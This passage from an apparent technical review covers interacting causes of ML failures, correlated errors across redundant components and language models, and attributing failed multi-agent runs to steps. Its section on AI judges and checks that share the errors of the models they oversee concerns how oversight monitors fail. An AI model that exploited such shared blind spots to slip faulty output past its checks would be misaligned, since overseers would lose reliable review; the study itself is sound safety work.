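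Qin and colleagues count an interaction as low-order if it involves up to a third of the words, which is four in a 13-word input, so their result does not mean that models depend mainly on pairs of words. Their standard is much looser than the one or two conditions that most failures need under NIST's interaction rule. High-order interactions may also be less stable partly because of how they are calculated. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores, so small changes in the scores can accumulate. Even an unstable interaction can be important, because a rare wrong answer could still depend on it.

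A thousand-word prompt contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, too many to test individually. *SPEX* (2025) uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the large interactions without testing every combination, and it works on inputs with more than 1,000 parts. On one sentiment task and two question-answering tasks, it reproduced models' outputs better than competing methods. The method relies on few interactions being large and, according to the paper, can fail when many are. Its success suggests that few interactions were large in those three tasks, but does not show that this holds generally.

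*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs because it uses a further pattern. When several words interact, smaller groups of those words usually interact too. This could help with testing, since a strongly interacting pair could alert engineers to a larger combination that contains it. A tester who relied on this pattern would still miss a combination whose parts all look harmless, like the failure that needs all three switches on.

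All of these methods explain correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and correct outputs also depend on interactions. For example, a model must combine the two words in "not refundable" to read the phrase correctly. To learn whether failures have simple causes, researchers would need to compare the interactions behind wrong answers with those behind right ones.

### Removing one misleading cue at a time

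Models can also learn to rely on unintended, misleading cues, which researchers call *shortcuts*. For example, if most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2022) studied images with several shortcuts and found that methods for removing one made models rely more on others.

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, removing known shortcuts can lead models to rely on unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once but still describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

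Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation in which the shortcuts do not interact inside the model at all. Suppose a classifier gives the bird a weight of 3, the background a weight of 4 and a watermark a weight of 2. Each cue adds its weight if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. With these made-up weights, training the model to ignore the watermark has the following effects:

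| Cues that mislead | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 (right) | 3 + 4 = 7 (right) |
| Watermark only | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 (right) | 3 + 4 = 7 (right) |
| Background only | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 (right) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |
| Both | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 (wrong) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |

The model now misclassifies images with a misleading background because it has lost a watermark that happened to help. This makes it appear to rely more on the background, although the background's weight is still 4. The worst total has risen from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this simple model, accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as training removes more shortcuts. If the team had removed the background shortcut first, the classifier would have been right in all four cases, because the bird's weight of 3 is greater than the watermark's 2.

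The cues are additive in the total but interact in the answer, since whether the watermark matters depends on whether the background misleads.

Alavi tested the explanation on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Removing the model's reliance on the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 85.8% on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Removing reliance on both the background and the watermark raised this lowest group accuracy to 98.2%. In a second experiment, Alavi added four artificial cues to images of cats and dogs and measured how much each cue changed the model's score for each image. Predictions made by adding these separate effects accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several cues were misleading.

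One prediction failed in the cat and dog experiment. Removing a shortcut should not have affected some groups of images, but they lost 8.5 points on average, mostly because the model could not recognise the animal well enough without help. Alavi also created the cues separately and placed them on the images independently, which may make their effects more additive than those of natural cues. The result comes from a single preprint, but it shows that interactions in a model's errors can come from a very simple mechanism.

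Alavi then gave the cat and dog model eight cues. Reversing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, checking for changed answers identified no cue worth removing, while measuring changes in the score identified all eight in every run. Engineers who vary one condition at a time and record only whether the system fails can miss causes for the same reason.

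### Factors outside the experiment

These experiments can reveal interactions only among the factors the experimenter chose to vary. *TestifAI* requires the user to decide which disturbances are likely and how severe they can be. An accurate prediction for blur, zoom and brightness doesn't show how the model will handle rain on the lens. When Alavi removed only four of the eight cues, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the remaining four could mislead the model. An experimenter who had listed only the four removed cues would have seen an improvement.

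The same limit appears in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the study of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on upright digits and then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its position on a map of similar images learned by a second network. The network was worse at classifying images with a pair of factor values that never occurred together in the training data. At a rotation of 45 degrees, it correctly classified 18% of these images and 49% of the others.

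Before the researchers added the fourth factor, they found no correlation between error and how well the test images covered the factor pairs in the training data. Rotation hardly changes whether a digit has a loop or how much ink it contains, so the first three factors were almost no help in identifying what had gone wrong. The researchers knew they needed a factor that responds to rotation because they had rotated the images themselves, but engineers investigating a failure in a deployed system seldom know in advance what has changed.

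## Experiments on components: repairing one and adding a second

Engineers may not know which conditions caused a failure, but they usually know which components their system has. They can repair one component at a time and measure how much the whole system improves. They can also add a second component that does the same job as the first, hoping the two will rarely fail on the same case. Both experiments test whether engineers can calculate a system's failure rate from figures for its components.

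### People standing in for better components

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model, which never sees the image, turns these words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker chooses the caption that best fits the image.

The team had no better versions of these components, so they paid online workers to correct the output of the existing ones for 1,000 images. The workers added words to the detector's list or removed words from it, marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the team ran the rest of the system and asked workers to rate the final caption.

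| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. This fit depends on measuring the gains in percentage points. If each repair instead multiplied the rate of unsatisfactory captions by a fixed factor, 19% would remain unsatisfactory after all three, but only 13% did. The experiment also contradicted the designers' expectation that the detector would matter more than the reranker.

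The gains from repairing two components separately can add up to the gain from repairing both, even when the components interact. Nushi and colleagues show a caption that mentions a blender when the photograph contains none. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Suppose ten captions fail in this way, and repairing the detector, the reranker or both would correct all ten. Suppose that in ten other captions the two components make separate mistakes, either of which is enough to spoil the caption. Repairing one component corrects none of these, while repairing both corrects all ten. Over all 20 captions, each repair alone corrects ten and the two together correct 20, so the separate gains add up exactly to the joint gain, although every failure involves an interaction.

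The captioning system probably had failures of both kinds. Most captions with language mistakes also had other problems, so repairing the language model alone gained little. Repairing the reranker alone could help only when at least one of its ten captions was satisfactory, which was true for 80.8% of the images. The joint repair produced satisfactory captions for a larger share than that, so the repairs to the earlier components probably gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

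### When a better component makes the system worse

Some corrections made captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities on the detector's list, such as "holding", the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting both objects and activities gave 68.0%, against 69.1% for objects alone. These net losses of 7 and 11 images in 1,000 could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can backfire. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Given a corrected list, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person. Nushi and colleagues attribute the losses from activity corrections to the language model, which often could not build a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

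A component may also do worse with better input because it has adapted to the old errors. Nushi and colleagues mention this possibility, though not as the cause of the losses they measured. Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe it from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In the shop's chatbot, for example, the retriever might give every passage a relevance score that is 0.2 too high. The shop's engineers find by trial and error that the answers are best when the chatbot ignores passages scoring below 0.7. If the retriever's supplier then corrects the scores, passages that used to score between 0.7 and 0.9 fall below the cut-off, and the chatbot stops using them. Its answers are worse until someone lowers the cut-off to 0.5.

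Sculley and colleagues summarise such problems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model weighs each input in combination with the others, so changing one input can alter how much the model relies on the rest. Teams make the problem worse when they train a second model to correct the first one's errors, and perhaps a third to correct the second's. This can end in what Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate harms the whole system. To reduce the risk, teams that depend on a component can keep using a frozen copy of its output until they have checked the new version, although the copy may go out of date.

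The principle is based on examples rather than measurements, and it gives no estimate of how large the changes are. An update can affect every part of a system too slightly to matter. The principle does explain why a supplier's evidence that a new version is better may not apply to the shop.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) trained a reranker together with a generator, the language model that writes the answer, and then replaced each with a standard model. The generator worked better with its own reranker than with a standard one. It had also learned to rely less on the exact order of the passages. This adaptation made the system more tolerant of a poor reranker, but it also limited how much a better reranker alone could help. An engineer who improved only the reranker might wrongly conclude that ranking hardly matters in such systems.

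### Do single repairs predict joint ones?

Systems like the shop's chatbot now have many optional parts, which researchers usually test one at a time. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations to see whether the gains from individual parts hold when engineers combine them. They scored retrieval from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant documents ranked higher in the first ten. The three largest gains came from adding a reranker, switching off a rule that favours varied passages, and adding a prefix about the source document to each passage.

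These gains add up to 46.6% over the baseline, but the pipeline that combined all three gained only 17.2%. Multiplying the gains instead of adding them would make the shortfall even larger. Across 17 combinations, the joint gain fell short of the sum by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%. Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques partly do the same job. The reranker already removes some of the unhelpful passages that switching off the variety rule would have removed, just as either repair would have removed the blender.

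The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. The retrieval scores come from 93 questions, and the combined pipeline is one of the paper's recommended configurations, so any other differences between its settings and the baseline's also affect the result. Levy and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages, and found that the combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains. They treat that finding as exploratory and consider the exact faithfulness scores, which come from an AI judge, approximate. An and colleagues found a similar difference between outcomes in their open models.

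*Beyond Component Strength* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. The system in that study declined to answer 40% of questions. Widening its search left the figure at 40%, and so did adjusting how confident it had to be before answering. When the researchers combined these two changes with a cross-check by several models, the figure fell to 2%. A plausible explanation is that most of these questions faced more than one obstacle, each sufficient to stop an answer. (Declining less often is an improvement only if the additional answers are correct.)

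Adding components can also lower performance. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an AI agent: tools, step-by-step reasoning, reflection on its own work, memory and planning. On 100 school mathematics problems, a small model scored 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five. Removing planning from the full set raised the score from 24% to 42%, a much larger change than planning's Shapley value of −5.7 points suggested, so the Shapley value was again a poor predictor of the effect of one repair. With only 100 problems, each score could be off by about ten points, but the 18-point gain from removing planning is large.

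The gains from separate repairs are therefore a reasonable guide to where a team should look first, but not to how much several repairs will gain together. Three repairs have only eight combinations, so a team can often test them all. Levy and colleagues studied eight design choices with 30,720 combinations, and they estimate that testing them all would cost over $600,000 in model fees alone. A cheaper approach is to build the intended system and remove one part at a time. For eight parts, this takes nine tests and shows what each part contributes to the system customers will use, but it may miss a much better combination. The results may also not hold as the document collection grows. In Levy and colleagues' study, the design that led on small collections was 13.7% behind on a collection of 200,000 documents.

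### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Adding a second component helps only if the two do not fail together. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers expected the versions to fail independently, which would make a wrong majority extremely rare.

Knight and Leveson tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

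The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' different surroundings had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts,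 not that it is useless. They tested only one problem, with programs of about a thousand lines or fewer.

Programs can fail together even if their authors share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the chatbot's wrong drafts concern ambiguous policies. Each of the shop's two checks misses 10% of these, independently of the other check, and catches all the rest. Each check still misses 1% of wrong drafts overall, but both miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, ten times what independence predicts. In a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for this problem, θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, and for two such versions

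P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. Any variation in difficulty adds to it, so separate development cannot guarantee independent failures even when the developers never communicate.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such failures would have been expected. The researchers traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

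Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. However, if the programs had failed independently, the expected 115 joint failures would have meant only about 0.3 failures per group. An engineer who calculated from the separate failure rates would have expected voting to remove almost every failure, but it removed about two-thirds.

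### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared architectures.

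Random choice is a weak baseline, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how attractive each wrong option is. If 70% of wrong answers go to one tempting option and 15% to each of the other two, models that choose independently will agree 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement on the first leaderboard may therefore come from tempting options.

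Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options. With four options and two models that are each right 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) / 3, or 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. (For the observed agreement, Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that the models assign to all the options, not just their top choices.)

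Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The similarity measure is calculated as if errors fell evenly on the wrong options, so tempting options raise it too. Part of the trend might arise because strong models err mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. They found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the trend. The explanation hardly matters for the shop, because two checks that accept the same tempting answer will miss the same faulty draft.

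A check can also make the same errors as the model it checks. Goel and colleagues asked models to judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The shop's checks can compare drafts with the current policy, which should help. But if a check uses the same language model as the chatbot, it may miss more of the chatbot's wrong drafts than a test on someone else's wrong drafts would suggest.

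### How much a second model adds

Research from 2026 suggests that stronger models do not solve the problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each judged what a teammate believed.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three wrong, measured | 16% | 9% |

The stronger model made errors about a third as often as the weaker one, but the rate at which all three copies were wrong fell by less than half. Cubing a single copy's error rate would underestimate this joint failure rate by a factor of about 5 for the weaker model and 60 for the stronger one.

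Models from different companies may not be much more independent than copies of one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model (one published for anyone to run) was only 0.07, so a less accurate second judge may catch more of the first one's errors than another leading model would. Shared origin mattered more in *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, where correlations were 0.67 within families of models and 0.53 between them.

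When every pair of answers has the same error correlation ρ, the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' estimates of unknown quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones. An unlimited number would be equivalent to 1 / 0.591, or about 1.7.

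Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that a group of 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3% of questions, considerably more than their average pairwise correlation implied. The estimate depends on only 16 questions out of 480 in one set and 6 out of 200 in another. Still, it suggests that tests of pairs may not predict the failure of a large group, although such predictions worked reasonably well for the image disturbances in *TestifAI*.

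A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A more accurate component can also make a redundant system worse if it shares more errors with the other components, as Sculley and colleagues warn. Suppose the shop's first check misses 20 of 1,000 wrong drafts and its second misses 10 others, so no wrong draft gets past both. The shop then replaces the first check with one that misses only 10. If these are the same 10 that the second check misses, all 10 now get past both checks.

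Testing the checks together would reveal this overlap, but only a very large test can show that joint misses are rare. If the shop sees none in 1,000 wrong drafts, it can be 95% confident only that the joint rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 wrong drafts without a joint miss. The shop could produce that many by altering correct answers, but those errors might be easier to catch than the chatbot's own. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

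## Studies that trace a failed agent run to one step

Researchers have tried to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure from the log of a single failed run, a task called *failure attribution*. The log lists steps such as a web search, a piece of code or a message to another agent. In a team of agents, one might plan the work, another browse the web and a third check the result. Engineers need to know where the failure came from before they can decide which component to repair.

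Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define "responsible" with a version of the but-for test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results when someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one. Step t passes the test if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Several steps in a run can pass, so Zhang and colleagues add a rule: take the earliest. That step is the *decisive error*.

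The result also depends on whether the agent reruns the steps after the corrected one or they are simply assumed to be correct. Suppose a shopping agent picks the wrong product at step 3 and misreads the delivery date at step 9, and either mistake is enough to spoil the order. If someone corrects step 3 and lets the agent carry on, it may well misread the date again, and the run still fails. Correcting only step 9 also fails, because the wrong product is still in the order. Zhang and colleagues, however, assume that the later steps become correct too. Correcting step 3 then makes the run succeed, because the assumption also removes the mistake at step 9. Their definition therefore counts step 3 as the one decisive error, although the run had two independent mistakes.

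### An invented fact and a checker that misses it

Some failures happen only when two mistakes are made. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a fact and a checker that fails to catch it two steps later. In the shop, an agent might claim at step 4 that customers have 60 days to return a tent, and the checker might approve the answer at step 6. Correcting either step would have kept the wrong answer from the customer, so both steps pass the but-for test.

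Under the earliest-error rule, the failure traces to step 4, but Chen and colleagues trace it to step 6. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and after step 4 the checker could still have prevented it. Their choice is reasonable because designers add a checker expecting other agents to make mistakes, and a better checker may catch errors from several of them. However, correcting step 4 removes the error at its source, which also helps in runs without a checker.

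Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the blame depends on the rest of the system. If the shop removes its checker, the decisive step moves back to step 4, even though the first agent does the same thing as before. "Inevitable" is also hard to apply to agents whose output is partly random. Even after the checker approves the answer, another agent might notice the error in one run out of a thousand. Annotators have to judge how unlikely a correction must be before they call the failure inevitable.

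The rule for deciding which step to blame also affects how concentrated failures appear. Chen and colleagues attribute about half of the failures they studied to agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code, and 18% to 29% to planners. A rule that blames the earliest error would shift some blame in the same runs from checkers to the agents whose work they check.

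### Datasets and labels

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the datasets below and introduces another, MP-Bench. Zhang and colleagues' dataset is Who&When, and Chen and colleagues' is TraceElephant.

| Dataset | Runs | Labelled by | What the labels name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Experts | One agent and one step |
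| TraceElephant | 220 | Experts | One component and one step |
| MP-Bench | 289 | Experts | Every step that an expert thinks led to the failure |
| Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy | 1,600 | Experts and software | Types of failure in the run as a whole |
| TracerTraj | 2,500 | Software | One agent and one step |

The taxonomy comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It can show which types of failure are common, but In and colleagues point out that it can't be used to test whether a method finds the right step.

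For Who&When, three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading logs. They divided the logs among themselves, discussed the ones they were unsure about (15% to 30% of each expert's share) and then checked each other's work. Under their written guideline, they had to choose an agent first, pick the one with the most serious mistake if several had made mistakes, and name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. This differs from the formal definition, because the most serious mistake need not be the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

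Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They also write that their three annotators divided the runs evenly, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover.

### Scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the experts' labels. Showing a model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. The best method for naming the step was to show the log one step at a time, which was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All three figures are averages over two kinds of log and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

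*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) compares newer methods. The table below gives the highest score in each category when the diagnosing model was not given the correct answer. The first group of logs comes from agent teams that an algorithm assembled, and each log has at most ten steps. Magentic-One is a team that engineers designed by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

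| Logs | Named correctly | Chance | First tests (2025) | Liao and colleagues' comparison (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled teams (126) | Agent | 29% | 51% | 69% |
| | Step | 19% | 17% | 50% |
| Magentic-One (58) | Agent | 12% | 53% | 74% |
| | Step | 4% | 9% | 33% |

In 2025, the best method did worse than chance at finding the step in the short logs. The 2026 step scores come from Liao and colleagues' own method, which starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the information that step relied on. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, this method beat the next-best one by two logs.

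A near miss counts as an error in these scores, although it may be good enough for an engineer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the best score on the Magentic-One logs was 43%.

Part of the difficulty is missing information. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. Some of the labels may therefore be educated guesses. On TraceElephant, a model that could see the inputs and the system's design found the step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. (In both cases it knew the correct answer or test result.)

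Mistakes made early in a run are harder to find than later ones. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later, when the log contains several other errors that are easier to notice.

### When experts mark different steps

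In and colleagues argue that a failed run often has several reasonable attributions, and that asking for one correct label is a mistake. For MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was, because they count a step only once even if all three experts marked it. When each expert's marks are counted separately, about 35% are on steps that neither of the other two marked.

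The explanation that In and colleagues give for some of the disagreement is convincing. Two experts can both understand the log but have different ideas of a correct run. One may think that the agents should have searched the web first, while the other considers it acceptable to start by writing code. The first will mark the decision to write code as the error, and the second will mark a later step.

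Other disagreements may have arisen because an expert missed a mistake in a long log. MP-Bench's experts also had no rule for choosing among mistakes and could mark as many as they liked. Chen and colleagues' annotators shared a rule and agreed fairly well. The MP-Bench results therefore don't show that experts would disagree as much if they all had to find, for example, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

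In and colleagues then asked language models to analyse each run three times and ranked the steps by how often a model named them. They scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the assembled teams' runs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

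From this, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by accepting only one answer. But the first tests on Who&When mainly used GPT-4o, an older model, so they changed the models, the labels and the scoring at once. Their results can't separate the effect of allowing several answers from the effect of better models. A score of 0.44 also leaves much room for improvement on long runs.

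Naming one step can still help a developer decide where to start. If a failure needed two mistakes, correcting either would have prevented it. Naming the checker is then a good repair suggestion, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the invented fact played no part. MP-Bench can also help, because a developer can start with the step that most experts marked.

Developers may also care more about which agent fails most often than about any single run. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the decisive error most often, although they rarely found the right step. This is weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than it seems, because random guessing would also point more often to an agent that takes more of the steps.

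### Replaying the run

An expert who labels a step as the cause of the failure is predicting that the run would have succeeded if that step had been corrected. Researchers can test this prediction by restoring the system to its state at that step, replacing the action, and letting the agents continue.

*DoVer* (2025) reports that corrections aimed at the suspected fault rescued 18% to 28% of failed runs on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems. The method could change only the messages from the agent that directs the others, so it could not repair a missing tool or a weakness in another agent. The remaining runs may have been misdiagnosed, or they may have had several faults or one that no message could fix.

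The successful rescues are also difficult to interpret, because a run may succeed the second time without any correction. *MASIF* (2026) controls for this by replaying each run both with the faulty step corrected and with it left unchanged. The effect of the correction is

ΔRR = RR(corrected) − RR(unchanged)

where RR is the share of failed runs that succeed on replay. The researchers sampled 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and task. In four of the seven, correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than leaving it alone. But in a system working on the same set of maths problems as *DoVer*'s, 42.1% of the failures succeeded with the faulty step left in place, and correcting it had no clear additional benefit.

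Much of *DoVer*'s 49% on maths problems could therefore be luck, although the two experiments may differ too much to subtract one figure from the other. The unchanged replays also show that many of the marked steps had not made failure inevitable. Those runs failed because of the marked step combined with later events, or because of later events alone.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures how the chance of success changes during a run by continuing the run many times from different points. In one attempt to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded. At step 6, the agent ran a harmless-looking file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 continuations from after that step succeeded. Undoing the search would have restored only about a 28% chance of success.

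In a close reading of four runs, the decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Older language models tended to pick the action that followed, such as a bad fix or a failing test. GPT-6 models picked the step where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full. They also named a decisive step in 8 of 10 successful runs, so even recent models can give a plausible cause for a failure that did not happen.

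The same study estimates how much a developer would gain by restarting a failed run after a particular point. Restarting at the decisive step would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 56%. Restarting once failure was practically certain would raise it to 53%, and a third rule based on the measured chances of success would raise it to 57%. These estimates assume that the system never restarts a run that is about to succeed. The definition of the critical step makes little difference, as long as someone has measured the chances of success. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 points.

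*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores models by replaying failed runs. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes a different action. The evaluator resets the system to that step, carries out the proposed action and lets the agent finish by itself. The evaluator repeats this several times, and the model's score is the share of replays that succeed. Experts don't have to agree on a label, and a model could earn full marks for correcting either the invented fact or the checker. But the score also depends on how well the agent performs afterwards, so the evaluator needs replays without the change to tell a good correction from a lucky run.

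### Runs with more than one fault

Correcting one mistake sometimes reveals another. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) describes an agent that calls a tool with an invalid argument name. Fixing the name makes the call work, but the tool is still the wrong one for the job. The method therefore allows several diagnoses of one run and keeps a correction only if the run then goes better.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they used replays to test candidate steps. They watched only the next three steps instead of running the task to the end, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system and a correct repair did not guarantee success. Their replays can confirm that a step was wrong, but not that it caused the run to fail.

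Some newer definitions also cover runs that no single correction would save. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still defines the decisive error as the step whose correction saves the run, if there is one. Otherwise, it is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Every run therefore gets a label, but the label doesn't show whether one repair would have been enough.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) allow the answer to include several agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. For their main test of finding steps, however, they look for only one agent and one step. Their trained model identifies the correct agent in 81% of runs and the correct step in 63%, the highest step score among these studies. The test uses TracerTraj, whose labels come from software that replays runs and inserts faults in them. A single inserted fault gives the model a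 definite step to find, which a natural failure may not have.

Researchers could directly measure how two mistakes combine by replaying a run many times under each of four conditions: neither mistake corrected, only the first corrected, only the second corrected, and both corrected. The success rates below are made up.

| | Neither corrected | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
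| Failure needs both mistakes | 5% | 80% | 75% | 82% |
| Either mistake is enough | 5% | 8% | 7% | 80% |

The interaction measure is 82 − 80 − 75 + 5 = −68 points in the first row and 80 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 70 points in the second. An invented fact that gets past a checker would produce results like the first row, and a developer could repair either mistake alone. The shopping agent's two mistakes would produce results like the second, and a developer who tried one repair at a time might wrongly reject both.

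### Why the scores are low

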